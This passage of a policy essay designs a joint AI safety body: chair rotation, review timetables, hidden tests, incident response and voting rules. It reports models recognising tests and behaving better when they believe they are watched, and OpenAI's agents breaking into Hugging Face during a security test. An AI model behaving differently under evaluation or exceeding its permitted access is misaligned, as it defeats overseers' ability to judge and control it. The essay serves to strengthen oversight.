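Rotation was only partly to blame. The members disagreed about Zimbabwe before the Congolese chair took over, and their need for consensus made the dispute hard to end. But rotation gave one side the authority to speak for the whole organisation. In an AI body, a chair who announced a clearance without the board's approval could do more damage, because a developer could release the model the same day.

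A chair's reputation can also drive away people the body needs. When the United Arab Emirates first chaired the Kimberley Process in 2016, the coalition of civil society groups that monitors the process boycotted it, partly because they considered Dubai's controls on the diamond trade too weak. Outside scientists might similarly refuse to advise a joint AI body while a company they distrusted held the chair. Even if they returned the following year, the body would have carried out reviews in the meantime without their advice.

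### Why the European Union kept one rotating chair and replaced another

The EU has used both systems. The Council presidency still changes every six months, but each group of three governments shares an 18-month programme, which is meant to keep each new presidency from starting afresh.

The European Council is a separate institution in which the heads of government set the EU's general direction. Its chair also used to rotate every six months, going to the leader of whichever country held the Council presidency. Since the Lisbon Treaty took effect in December 2009, the leaders have elected a president by qualified majority for a term of two and a half years, renewable once. The president cannot hold national office at the same time. The leaders can end the term early, also by qualified majority, for serious misconduct or if the president is unable to do the job.

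Supporters of the change argued that a prime minister could not easily run a country and prepare European summits at once. Priorities shifted every six months, and foreign governments had to deal with a new representative each time. With the EU grown to 27 members, a country would wait more than 13 years between turns, so hardly any leader would get to use what they had learned. Smaller countries worried that a permanent president would serve the larger ones. The rotating presidency survived in the Council of Ministers partly because it treats all governments as equals.

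A joint body with a rotating chair would face some of the EU's problems, including lost continuity, but not its long waits between turns. With five members and one-year terms, a company would get the chair back after five years, when some of the people who did the work the first time may still be there. The most useful part of the EU precedent is the requirement that the president give up national office, since a longer term alone would not make the president independent.

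Hungary's 2024 presidency of the Council of the EU shows what can happen when a rotating chair passes to a member that the others distrust. In June 2023 the European Parliament questioned whether Hungary could credibly hold the presidency, given its long dispute with the EU over the rule of law, but the member governments let its turn go ahead. Within days of taking over in July 2024, the Hungarian prime minister, Viktor Orbán, travelled to Moscow and Beijing without a mandate from the other leaders. The European Commission responded by sending civil servants instead of commissioners to informal meetings in Hungary. The other governments complained but let Hungary serve until its term ended in December.

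Waiting was tolerable because six months is a short time in EU lawmaking, but a frontier model might be its developer's best product for no longer than that.

### How long should a term last?

Long terms give a chair time to learn the job, but they weaken whatever discipline comes from rotation. Suppose that a new chair needs three months to become competent. With five companies and the same discount factor as before, the trade-off looks like this:

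| Term | Share of the term spent learning | Wait for the last rival's turn | Value today of its retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 50% | 2 years | 0.49*L* |
| 1 year | 25% | 4 years | 0.24*L* |
| 2 years | 13% | 8 years | 0.06*L* |
| 3 years | 8% | 12 years | 0.01*L* |

If terms are long enough for a chair to become good at the work, the last company in the rotation waits so long for its turn that it has almost no leverage over the first. A body with three members would reduce this problem somewhat, since the longest wait under two-year terms would be four years, but it would also make favours easier to trade.

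The best evidence on term length comes from Argentina, where lotteries decided how long some politicians would serve. After the return of democracy in 1983, about half the members of the lower house drew two-year terms and the rest drew four-year terms. Ernesto Dal Bó and Martín Rossi compared the two groups in *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians* (2011). Because the terms were assigned by lot, any large difference in the members' work was probably due to term length rather than talent or ambition. Members with four-year terms did better on measures such as attendance and the number of bills they introduced. Dal Bó and Rossi found a similar pattern in the Senate, where a 2001 lottery assigned terms of two, four or six years.

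Dal Bó and Rossi suggest that legislative work is an investment. A bill or a reputation for expertise takes time to produce benefits, so people work harder when they expect to be around for the results. If politicians worked hard mainly out of fear of the next election, one would expect longer terms to reduce their effort.

A study of American state senates found a result similar to Argentina's. Some of these senates use lotteries to give members two-year or four-year terms after redistricting, and Rocío Titiunik studied three of them in *Drawing Your Senator from a Jar* (2016). Across the three, senators with two-year terms abstained more often and introduced fewer bills, and they did not seem more responsive to their constituents.

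These studies are good evidence that short terms reduce effort. A rotating chair may have even less reason than a short-term senator to invest in the job, because legislators can seek re-election, whereas a company that has just finished its turn usually has to wait while other members take theirs. But a joint body also needs its chair to be impartial, and a chair who plans to favour an employer could do so more thoroughly in four years than in one.

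Audit research deals more directly with whether a newcomer catches problems that a long-serving person misses. Many countries require the partner in charge of a company's audit to hand over to another partner after a fixed number of years, often five, so that auditor and client do not become too comfortable with each other. In *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (2014), Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang studied whether this works in China. They counted audit adjustments, the corrections auditors make to a client's draft accounts. Adjustments were more frequent in the new partner's first year and in the departing partner's last.

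The increase in the last year is the more interesting result for a joint body. Partners apparently take more care when they know a colleague will soon inspect the files, even without a threat of retaliation. This supports the idea that rotation can work through inspection.

American evidence is less encouraging. In *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (2021), Brandon Gipper, Luzi Hail and Christian Leuz used data from the US audit regulator. They found no decline in audit quality over a partner's tenure, and little sign that a fresh look improved quality after the mandatory change at five years. Audit hours were higher early in a partner's tenure, which suggests that new partners need extra time to learn the client. Audit firms also seem to plan these handovers carefully, so the new partner may arrive well prepared.

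Both studies could be right, because they cover different countries and measure quality differently. Neither looks at a partner handing the files to someone from a competing firm. A competitor would have a stronger motive to look for mistakes, but also more to offer in exchange for overlooking them.

This evidence favours a term of several years over a one-year term for a chair with real responsibilities, but it does not show which length is best. Four years would give a chair enough time to learn the job and see how some of the body's early verdicts turned out, while still giving the board a regular chance to replace a mediocre one. The term should probably not be renewable, because a chair who wants a second term has a reason to please whoever grants it. The drawback is that a good chair has to leave. The first chair should perhaps serve only two years, since the founders will be choosing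 someone for a job that may change a great deal if voluntary reviews become mandatory.

### Choosing the order

A joint body that rotates its chair among companies has to decide who goes first. A fixed order is simple and gives everyone time to prepare, but it also gives the founders an advantage. With three founders and one-year terms, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would hold the chair for the first three years, before any company that joined later, and the body will probably write most of its standards in that time.

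Drawing each chair by lot would make it harder to time a submission or plan an exchange of favours years ahead, but it would spread the incentives across rivals without removing them. If the order is drawn at random, the expected value of retaliation at the start of a cycle is about 0.44*L* for every rival, the average of the one-year figures in the first table. In the earlier example, that is $26.6 million, too little to protect any of the four from a delay worth $30 million. A return favour would be worth $22.2 million on average, enough to make leniency towards all four worthwhile. The comparison could come out differently with other numbers.

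If the board elected the chair, members could pass over an unsuitable candidate. But companies would then have to campaign for the position, and lenient treatment would be an obvious promise to make. If the chair only runs meetings, rotating the position in a fixed order is good enough and much less trouble.

In the Kimberley model, the vice-chair succeeds the chair, which can make each handover easier. A company would serve one year as deputy and then one as chair, so the person taking over would already know the open cases. The EU's groups of three apply the same idea over a longer period. But the chair and deputy would have the most to gain from going easy on each other, since the deputy's turn comes next, and they would work together every week. A deputy from a member company should therefore take no part in release reviews, even if reviewing would be useful training.

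### Skipping a company under investigation

It seems wrong for a company to chair a safety body that is investigating it, but it is hard to decide what counts as an investigation. If any complaint is enough, a rival can take away a company's turn as chair by filing one.

Government action is not a reliable trigger either. In June 2026 it would have disqualified Anthropic over the disputed export-control order, which lasted only 18 days. A rule that skipped every company with a recent containment failure would have excluded OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta by November, leaving very few candidates. Such a rule might also lead companies to report fewer incidents.

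A better rule would skip a company only after the independent directors had reviewed the evidence and found a serious case to answer. The company would take its turn later if the case closed in its favour. An independent director should chair in its place, because if the next company in line moved up, it would have a reason to encourage the investigation.

The EU has changed the order of its Council presidency before, but it has never forced a member to give up its turn. Britain was due to hold the presidency in the second half of 2017 but gave up its place after voting to leave the EU, and the other governments brought Estonia forward by six months. That was easy because Britain agreed. Hungary's case suggests that members will be reluctant to skip a government that wants its turn, especially if they have no agreed procedure and each can imagine being skipped next.

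### Removing a chair early

A chair who leaks a developer's launch date should not stay until the end of the term. But if removal is too easy, companies can use it to punish a chair for a verdict they dislike. The by-laws should list the grounds for removal. These should include leaking confidential material, hiding a conflict of interest, interfering in a review and being unable to work, but not making an unpopular decision.

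Nine directors on the 15-seat board proposed earlier would be independent. If the chair is one of them, removal could require six votes from the other eight. The company directors could present evidence but would not vote. This protects the chair from the companies, but it leaves the decision to close colleagues who may be slow to act. Any three directors should be able to force a vote, and the body should publish the reasons for the result. During a serious inquiry, a simple majority of those eight could suspend the chair for up to 30 days to stop further damage without settling the case.

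The by-laws also need to cover a chair who changes employers, since AI researchers and executives often move between companies. If a chair from OpenAI took a job at Anthropic halfway through a term, the two companies might disagree about whether the turn belonged to OpenAI or to the person. The simplest rule is that the chair gives up the post on changing employers, and an independent director serves until the next scheduled handover. An independent chair who accepted a job at a member company would have to leave at once, and should stop handling confidential material when the job talks begin.

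### An independent chair with rotating deputies

The companies in a body that reviews releases could share responsibility for its general business without taking turns as chair. An independent chair could then run the reviews and serve long enough to become good at it.

| Design | Main advantage | Main weakness | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company chair, six-month terms | A bad turn ends quickly | Half the term may go on learning | Calls and incident reports |
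| Company chair, one-year terms, deputy succeeds | Each chair has some training | The chair and deputy can trade leniency | Research and shared practice |
| Company chair, three-year terms | Time to become competent | One company appears to own the body | Hard to justify |
| Independent chair, four-year term, rotating company deputies | No product to protect, and all members take part | Depends on insiders for technical advice | Release reviews |

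Under the last design, the companies would take turns providing a deputy for a year. The deputy would help plan research, organise the exchange of incident reports and bring members' complaints to the chair. An independent director, as proposed earlier, would take over whenever the chair had to stand aside or could not attend, and the company deputy would never serve as chair, even temporarily.

The company deputies could also check how the body scheduled past reviews, the one job for which a rival is well suited. Once a model is on sale, its launch date is no longer secret, so the deputy could examine the scheduling record and ask the independent directors to look into any unexplained delay or unusually quick clearance. Each deputy would know that the next one, from another company, could examine the same records. This keeps the inspection that seemed to help in the Chinese audits without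 giving anyone the power to hold up a competitor's model.

The companies may resist this arrangement because it gives them less control, and a founding company might reasonably ask why it should pay for a body that it will never chair. It would still have a seat on the board and a regular turn as deputy, and no competitor would chair the body either. If the chair rotated each year among five members, a rival would hold it for four years out of every five.

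## How would a review of a model before release work?

In Hassabis's brief description of a release review, a developer would voluntarily share a frontier model with the standards body "up to 30 days before release". The body would revise its tests regularly, "perhaps quarterly to start", and replace any that had become outdated or too easy. Hassabis does not say who would act on which day, and a developer or its rivals could exploit any step that the rules leave vague.

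Suppose company A plans to release a new model and company B sells its closest competitor. A joint body could review A's model on this timetable:

| Step | Who acts | Business days |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A tells the secretariat that a model is coming | At least 20 before submission |
| Submission | A provides access and documents, and the secretariat checks them | 2 |
| Testing | Testers examine the model and its safeguards | 20 |
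| Draft finding | Reviewers write up the evidence | 3 |
| Reply | A corrects errors and marks trade secrets | 3 |
| Verdict | The board votes | 2 |
| Appeal, if any | A panel that took no part in the review | 5 |
| Publication | The secretariat | On the day of release |
| Follow-up | Testers examine the public version | Within 60 after release |

The steps from submission to verdict take 30 business days, or six weeks.

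### Notice, submission and testing

Early notice from a company gives the secretariat time to find testers with the right expertise and check them for conflicts of interest. The notice also reveals roughly when the company will launch its model, so only the staff who schedule reviews should see it. Some companies might book places for models they may never finish, so a company should lose its place if its model arrives more than two weeks late.

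A and the testers should agree on access at this stage. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends settling evaluators' rights to systems, information and staff in advance, which makes it harder for a developer to restrict access after the evaluators find something worrying.

The access testers need depends on the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels. With black-box access, testers can only put questions to the model and read its output. Grey-box access also lets them see some of its internal workings, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word, and train it further on their own data. White-box access gives them full access to its internal workings. They suggest that black-box access might suit a minor update, grey-box access a significant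 jump in capability, and white-box access a case where the decision to deploy depends on the result. Every release review is such a case, but white-box access also carries the greatest risk of theft, so a joint body would probably have to reserve it for the most capable models.

Testers also need to know that the model they test is the one that will be released. During one assessment, OpenAI gave SecureBio several versions of GPT-5.6 Sol, and SecureBio reported mainly on the one it was told was representative of the launch candidate. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change significantly over 20 business days. The secretariat could record a digital fingerprint of the model's files at submission and compare it with the fingerprint of the released version. If the two differed, testers would repeat a sample of the tests.

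If time is short, testers should start with the tests that could change the verdict. France's national institute for AI evaluation gives similar advice in a paper summarised by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). A harder problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave better than it would in use. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted by NPR, thinks models are becoming so aware of their situation that the field is losing its ability to evaluate how they act when they believe nobody is watching or controlling them. More testing time won't fix that, which is one reason to keep checking the model after release.

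### The draft, the verdict and the appeal

The developer should see the draft finding but have no control over its conclusions. SecureBio, for example, lets developers point out confidential business information in a draft, but they cannot remove unfavourable results. If SecureBio cuts anything, it says whether the cuts materially affect its conclusions.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has a more formal exchange with drug companies. In a standard review, its assessors' report is due on day 82, a list of questions on day 120 and a list of outstanding issues on day 180. A joint body could not take that long, since a frontier model might be out of date by then. But it could copy the written exchange, which leaves a record of what the reviewers asked and how the company answered.

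A might use its reply to announce that it has already fixed the problem. The fix should count only after testers have repeated the failed test, and the clock should stop while A prepares it. The board would then vote under the decision rule in its by-laws and reach one of four verdicts:

- **Clear:** Testers completed the required tests and found no serious danger that the safeguards fail to contain.
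- **Clear with conditions:** The release is safe enough only if A does something specific, such as selling only to vetted customers until a filter passes a further test. Each condition needs a deadline and a way to check it.
- **Delay:** Testers found a serious danger that A has not contained. The verdict identifies the danger and the evidence that would end the delay.
- **No finding:** The evidence supports none of the other verdicts, because testers had too little access or could not finish.

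The last verdict, "no finding", is the easiest to abuse. If A expected a bad result, it could withhold access and then announce that the reviewers had found nothing wrong. The body should therefore publish the reason for every "no finding" and state that the model has not been cleared. If the body's own staff prevented a finding, it should give A a firm date for finishing the review.

A could appeal to a panel of outside scientists on the grounds that the reviewers got a fact wrong, broke the procedure or had a conflict of interest. New evidence would go back to the testers. The verdict would stand during the appeal, since otherwise A could avoid a delay by appealing.

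A would never appeal a verdict that was too lenient, and B would not have seen the evidence. A reviewer who disagrees with a clearance should therefore be able to refer it to the same panel before release. This might delay some safe models by a week, but without it the appeals process could correct only wrongful blocks, not wrongful clearances.

On release day, the body should publish its verdict, the dates when evaluators had access to the model, and which tests they ran or left unfinished. It should withhold details that would help someone make a weapon or bypass a safeguard. Evaluators also need the right to publish independently, in case the body's summary is too favorable.

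### Is 30 days enough?

Thirty calendar days contain 20 to 22 weekdays. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Testing for that long would take up nearly all of the 30 days. If the other steps took ten business days, as in the timetable above, testers would have only 10 to 12 left.

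Hassabis's wording weakens the review window further, because "up to 30 days" would allow a developer to submit a model three days before release. Fortune (2026) reported the proposal as "at least 30 days", which would be a much better rule.

In practice, outside evaluators have had far less time. They got about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, 2026, and did not systematically assess whether users could get around the model's safeguards. It had four business days with GPT-6 Astra and reduced the scope of its work.

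GPT-5.6 Sol may be the most worrying case. SecureBio tested the model's biology capabilities before release but assessed its biology safeguards only after the first customers had access. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90%. A release review might have responded with a conditional clearance, and OpenAI did start with a small group of trusted organisations. But as far as the report shows, nobody outside OpenAI had measured this shortfall when those organisations got the model.

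Ten to 12 days would be two or three times what SecureBio had for these models. Charnock and colleagues still consider three weeks or less too short to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat failed runs, so evaluators often find only obvious problems. They base this judgement on published evaluations and discussions with experts. Nobody seems to have given two equally good teams the same model for different periods and compared what they found, so it is hard to say how much a fourth week adds.

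More time would not have filled every gap in the testing, and better access can make up for some lost time. GPT-5.5 refused so many of SecureBio's protein-design tasks that little was left to measure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied a version without learned refusals, which got much further on such tasks.

Thirty calendar days is probably enough for a model that closely resembles one the body has already reviewed, if the secretariat has arranged access and testers beforehand. A model that is much more capable than earlier ones needs about six weeks. Testers could begin with a nearly finished version while A completed its own checks, then repeat the most important tests on the final version. This would shorten the delay to A's release, though some of the early work would be wasted.

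### Tests that developers have not seen

Hidden tests of the kind Hassabis proposes, known as held-out tests, guard against models that have learned the answers.

OpenAI's model Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The company worried that the test had leaked into the training data, so it built a new one from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. The suspicion of a leak was reasonable, but Astra's high score reflected real ability.

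Leaked test questions can distort a review in either direction. A model that has memorised the answers to a test of dangerous knowledge will seem more dangerous than it is. But if a developer has trained the model to refuse the exact prompts in a safeguard test, it will seem safer than it is. Overstating safety is worse for the public, and developers have more reason to let it happen.

The body could keep one set of questions private and share a similar set with developers, as SecureBio does. A model that does much better on the shared set than on the private one has probably learned the shared questions. SecureBio also reports only overall scores, so that developers cannot target specific tasks, and forbids them to train on any part of its tests.

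Quarterly updates can make results hard to compare, because A and B may face different tests a few weeks apart. DualChem, a held-out chemistry test that Scale AI developed with the US government's testing centre, has 600 questions, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. If a joint body replaced the 150 oldest questions in a test of that size each quarter, no question would last more than a year, and models reviewed one quarter apart would still face 450 of the same questions.

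If test questions are secret, A cannot challenge the bad ones. The body should therefore have outside scientists check each hidden test, and it should publish retired questions that are harmless. It also needs to stop A from recording the questions when testers send them to a model on A's servers. A contract can forbid this, but testers should still assume that some questions will leak, and should replace questions faster if scores rise suspiciously.

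### What the review should cover

A review should examine what the model can do and whether its safeguards hold. The version of GPT-5.6 Sol without learned refusals set a record on a task that involved evading the screening of DNA orders, while the launch version refused the task. Reviewers who tested only the launch version would have missed this capability. If the safeguards worked, results from the unrestricted version alone would have overstated the danger to the public.

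The review should also cover updates, or A could submit a cautious version and improve it a week later. Reviewing every small change in full would overwhelm the body, so A could file a short notice for each update and go through a new review only if the update gave the model new tools, weakened a safeguard or raised its score on a dangerous capability by more than a fixed amount. Staff could test a random sample of the rest, since A would still measure most of its updates itself.

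Models that a company uses only internally are harder to cover. During a security test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and code. A review triggered by a public release could come too late to prevent such an incident, and it would miss a model that the company never releases. OpenAI is holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, so a body that reviewed only releases would have no reason to examine it yet.

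OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires an internal safety review before the model moves to the next stage. A joint body could send two testers to the company's offices to check the evidence for the move to internal deployment. They would report only whether the company had followed its process and whether the evidence supported its decision. This check is weaker than testing the model directly, but developers are much more likely to accept it for their most secret work.

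### Who should do the testing?

The body's own staff could keep the hidden tests secure and run them the same way on every model. But employing permanent experts in virology, chemistry and hacking would be expensive, and a single team may miss the same kind of problem every time. The staff would also depend on an organisation that the developers fund.

Accredited outsiders bring a wider range of knowledge, since few joint bodies could employ experienced specialists in every field. For GPT-5.5, SecureBio used three specialists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience, who spent about 22 hours questioning the model by hand.

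The outside evaluators also have conflicts of interest, partly because there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide. NPR reports that METR has disclosed using AI companies' products without paying for all the computing power, and working in a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. The consulting firm Accenture, which will embed evaluators at Anthropic, has a separate business relationship to promote Anthropic's tools. If the joint body chose the evaluators and paid them from its general budget, A could not pick a friendly evaluator or drop a critical one.

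A government institute has no product to sell and can use classified information about weapons. But the US testing centre, CAISI (since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI), has been unstable. According to Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, a director hired in April lost the job within days, and a replacement resigned after a few months. The centre's staff now report informally to the White House, which has led critics to fear political interference. A joint body should use such an institute for classified tests but should not depend on it for the whole review.

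Rival developers know a lot about how models fail, and OpenAI and Anthropic were frank when they tested each other's models in 2025, but those models were already on sale. A developer testing a rival's model before launch would learn the rival's plans and might profit from exaggerating a fault. Developers can still help without access to the model by suggesting attacks for the body's staff to try. After release, they can attack the public version themselves, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5.

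The body's staff should probably run the standard and hidden tests, while accredited outsiders look for problems those tests miss. If their findings disagree, the reviewers should include both in the draft.

### Keeping secrets from rivals

Testers should do no other work for the body, such as writing standards with company B's engineers. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator who works for several AI companies can pass on know-how without meaning to. A tester who has seen an efficient technique at company A may find it hard to forget when engineers at company B describe a similar problem.

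Few other people need to see the file. Directors from competing companies would already have to stand aside from the vote, so they don't need the full results.

| Information | Scheduling staff | Testers on the case | Independent directors | Directors from competitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned launch date | Yes | No | At the verdict | After A announces it |
| Hidden test questions | No | Yes | On request | No |
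| Full results | No | Yes | Yes | No, only the published version |
| Model's internal workings | No | If the tests require it | No | No |

Testers who change employer are harder to control. A cooling-off period would stop someone from testing one developer's model in May and joining a competitor in June. However, California, where several frontier developers are based, generally does not enforce contracts that bar people from working for a competitor. The body could instead require six months' notice and keep departing testers on full pay without access to new cases. By the time they left, most of what they knew would concern models already on sale. The body would have to budget for these salaries, and some good candidates might refuse the long notice period.

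The model should normally stay on A's servers. If the body stored every member's unreleased models in one building, a single break-in could expose them all. Testers could connect through devices that A manages, using accounts that expire after the review. Logs could record what they open. For white-box tests, they could work in a secure room at A's offices.

These precautions also let A watch the testers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that a developer with too much control over access, notes or records could undermine an evaluator's independence. Testers should therefore keep their notes and draft conclusions on the body's machines. A security officer from outside A could check that the notes contain no model files or other material that testers agreed not to take.

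### When a danger appears after release

Hassabis expects developers to work with the standards body on critical vulnerabilities found after release, but he does not describe how. An emergency procedure has to be fast enough to limit harm without giving B an easy way to get A's product withdrawn. One version would work like this:

1. **At once:** A duty officer takes the report and tells A's security team. If the danger is immediate, the chief executive also warns the government.
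2. **Within 24 hours:** Two testers without conflicts of interest try to reproduce the problem on A's model and on comparable models already on sale.
3. **Within 48 hours:** Three independent directors choose the narrowest measure that would contain the danger. They might ask A to block a technique, switch off a feature, limit access to vetted customers or withdraw the model.
4. **After 14 days:** The measure lapses unless the board renews it on the evidence.
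5. **Once it is safe:** The body publishes what happened, including who made the report.

The comparison with other models could have tested Anthropic's claim that weaker models could produce the same exploit as Fable 5. Testers might have settled this question within a day, but they would have needed longer to check whether the technique gave access to more dangerous abilities. If other models shared the flaw, their developers would need a private warning too.

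A developer should not delete evidence while it fixes the problem. Three US agencies issued voluntary practices in October 2026 for incidents during training and evaluation, and much of their advice would also apply after release. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies advise operators to preserve the model and its environment as far as an investigation requires, and to check that monitoring, logging and shutdown controls work before restarting any agents.

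If A refused to cooperate, the directors' options would depend on the body's power over its members. With an open-weight model, even a cooperative developer could not recall copies people had already downloaded. Reviewers should therefore judge such a model before release by what it can do without its safeguards, since users can remove them.

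## What voting rule should decide a review?

Reviewers who study the same model can disagree about how dangerous it is, so a joint body needs a rule for turning their opinions into one verdict. The rule also determines whether the body more often blocks safe models or clears dangerous ones. It will block many safe models if one objection is enough, and clear many dangerous ones if blocking takes a unanimous vote.

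### Counting the errors

Suppose five reviewers examine a model separately, and each either flags it as dangerous or passes it. In this invented example, each reviewer has a 0.8 chance of flagging a dangerous model and a 0.2 chance of flagging a safe one. Their errors are independent, so one reviewer's error does not make another's more likely.

If three flags block a model, the chance of blocking a dangerous one is the sum of the chances of three, four and five flags:

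10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.942

The 10 is the number of different groups of three reviewers who could raise the flags, and the 5 is the number of groups of four. Swapping 0.8 and 0.2 gives the chance of blocking a safe model.

| Flags needed to block | Equivalent rule | Dangerous models blocked | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unanimity to clear | 99.97% | 67% |
| 2 | Two-thirds to clear | 99.3% | 26.3% |
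| 3 | Simple majority | 94.2% | 5.8% |
| 4 | Two-thirds to block | 73.7% | 0.7% |
| 5 | Unanimity to block | 32.8% | 0.03% |

With five reviewers, two-thirds means four votes. A two-thirds rule is strict if clearing a release takes four votes and lenient if blocking it does, so the by-laws have to specify which decision needs the two-thirds majority.

The best threshold depends on how common dangerous models are and how the harm of a wrongful clearance compares with that of a wrongful block. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous. Lowering the threshold from four flags to three catches about 20 more dangerous models and blocks about 46 more safe ones, or 2.25 safe models blocked for each extra dangerous one caught. Lowering it again to two flags catches only about five more dangerous models and blocks about 184 more safe ones, or 36 for each extra catch. Three flags is therefore the best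 threshold if a wrongful clearance does between 2.25 and 36 times as much harm as a wrongful block.

A body worried about engineered pandemics could easily put that ratio above 36, especially if a block only means two more months of testing. If it does, the body should act on two flags. Reasonable people will disagree about the ratio, so the body should settle it in advance.

### Interested votes and recusal

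Now suppose one of the five reviewers works for a rival and flags every model. Under the three-flag rule, mistakes by two of the other four are then enough to block a safe model, and wrongful blocks rise from 5.8% to 18.1%. If the reviewer works for the developer instead and never flags its model, three of the other four have to flag a dangerous model to block it, and detection falls from 94.2% to 81.9%.

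| Flags needed to block | Safe models blocked if a rival always flags | Dangerous models blocked if the developer never flags |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.8% |
| 2 | 59.0% | 97.3% |
| 3 | 18.1% | 81.9% |
| 4 | 2.7% | 41.0% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 0% |

Unanimity is the voting rule most vulnerable to a single interested vote. A rival can block any release if clearing it must be unanimous, and the developer can veto any finding against itself if blocking must be unanimous. A majority rule limits the damage in both cases but doesn't remove it.

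Giving both the rival and the developer a vote does not solve the problem, because their votes cancel out and the other three reviewers decide the verdict. Together, those three catch 89.6% of dangerous models and wrongly block 10.4% of safe ones.

Recusal removes the conflict of interest, but the body must also decide how many flags should block a release when a seat is empty. If the developer's employee stands aside and the threshold stays at three flags, the remaining four reviewers catch 81.9% of dangerous models, the same as if the employee had stayed and voted to clear. If the threshold drops to two, they wrongly block 18.1% of safe models, the same as if a rival had taken the seat and voted to flag. To restore the original error rates, the body needs a substitute who is just as competent and has no conflict of interest. It should keep a list of substitutes and draw one by lot whenever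 a reviewer is recused.

### Why five reviewers may count as fewer

The mathematical case for using several reviewers goes back to the jury theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives two premises: each voter has the same chance of being right, which is above one half, and voters are right or wrong independently of one another. If both premises hold, the chance that a majority vote is right rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty. In the example, one reviewer catches 80% of dangerous models, a majority of three catches 89.6%, and a majority of nine catches 98%.

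Independence is the harder premise to satisfy. A secret ballot stops people from influencing one another's votes, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they can still make the same mistake because they saw the same evidence or learned the same methods. For example, five reviewers of an AI model may all rely on one hidden test. If the model detects the test and behaves well during it, all five can misjudge the model.

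Suppose one dangerous model in ten recognises the shared test, and each reviewer has only a 0.2 chance of flagging it. If each reviewer flags the other nine with probability 0.867, a single reviewer still catches 80% of dangerous models overall. A majority vote of five reviewers then catches 88.8%, compared with 94.2% if their errors were independent. With 25 reviewers, a majority vote catches only about 90%, compared with 99.96% if their errors were independent, and adding more reviewers would hardly help. For models that recognise the test, adding reviewers lowers the detection rate, from 20% with one reviewer to 5.8% with a majority vote of five.

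Reviewers who share assumptions may all dismiss the same warning. This could happen if they all trained at the same few laboratories and believe that a model can't help a novice with a certain laboratory step. Once the body has three or four competent reviewers, a different kind of test would probably help more than another person reading the same results. Each reviewer should also write down a finding before seeing anyone else's.

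The premise about competence can also mislead. If nine models in ten are safe, a reviewer who clears everything is right 90% of the time but never catches a dangerous one. The body should measure reviewers' accuracy on dangerous and safe models separately, for example by testing them on older models with known flaws.

Too much agreement is also a reason for suspicion. *When Consensus Acquits* analyses a rule of the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, that acquitted a defendant if the judges voted unanimously to convict. The paper argues that when someone may have captured the judges, a unanimous verdict can be less trustworthy than one with some dissent. Five independent reviewers of the kind described here would pass a safe model unanimously only 32.8% of the time, so ten unanimous clearances in a row would be very surprising. The most likely explanation might be shared evidence or easy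 cases rather than capture, but the body should find out which.

### Why honest reviewers may vote against their own findings

People often assume that requiring unanimity protects against the error they fear most. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, showed how it can do the opposite. They modelled a jury that must be unanimous to convict and considered a juror whose own evidence points to innocence. The juror might reason as follows:

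1. My vote changes the verdict only if every other juror votes to convict.
2. If they all do, they have probably each seen signs of guilt.
3. Their evidence together outweighs mine, so I should vote to convict.

Other jurors with doubts can reason the same way, so a vote to convict no longer reliably reflects what a juror saw. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found that unanimity may make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals common, and that a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent person. In their model, these errors disappear in very large juries under any rule that requires a fixed fraction of votes short of unanimity.

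For a safety body, the equivalent danger is a rule that clears a model only if every reviewer votes to pass it. A reviewer who has seen a worrying result knows that her flag decides the outcome only if the other four pass the model. If one model in ten is dangerous and the others vote honestly, the chance that a model is dangerous when only she has flagged it is 1 in 577, so she may reasonably decide that she misread the result.

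If every reviewer thinks this way, they settle into a pattern in which a reviewer with a worrying result does equally well by flagging the model or passing it. When a wrongful clearance is nine times as harmful as a wrongful block, such a reviewer passes the model about 56% of the time. The body then catches 88.9% of dangerous models and wrongly blocks 37.2% of safe ones, which is worse on both counts than the three-flag rule. With 12 reviewers instead of five, the share of dangerous models the body clears rises from 11.1% to 13.9%.

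Real people behave only partly as this theory predicts. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) put groups of three or six through a similar decision in a laboratory. Under unanimity, a large fraction of participants did vote to convict when their private information pointed to innocence. But the groups' verdicts fit the theory less well than the individual votes did, and wrongful convictions were rarer under unanimity than under majority rule.

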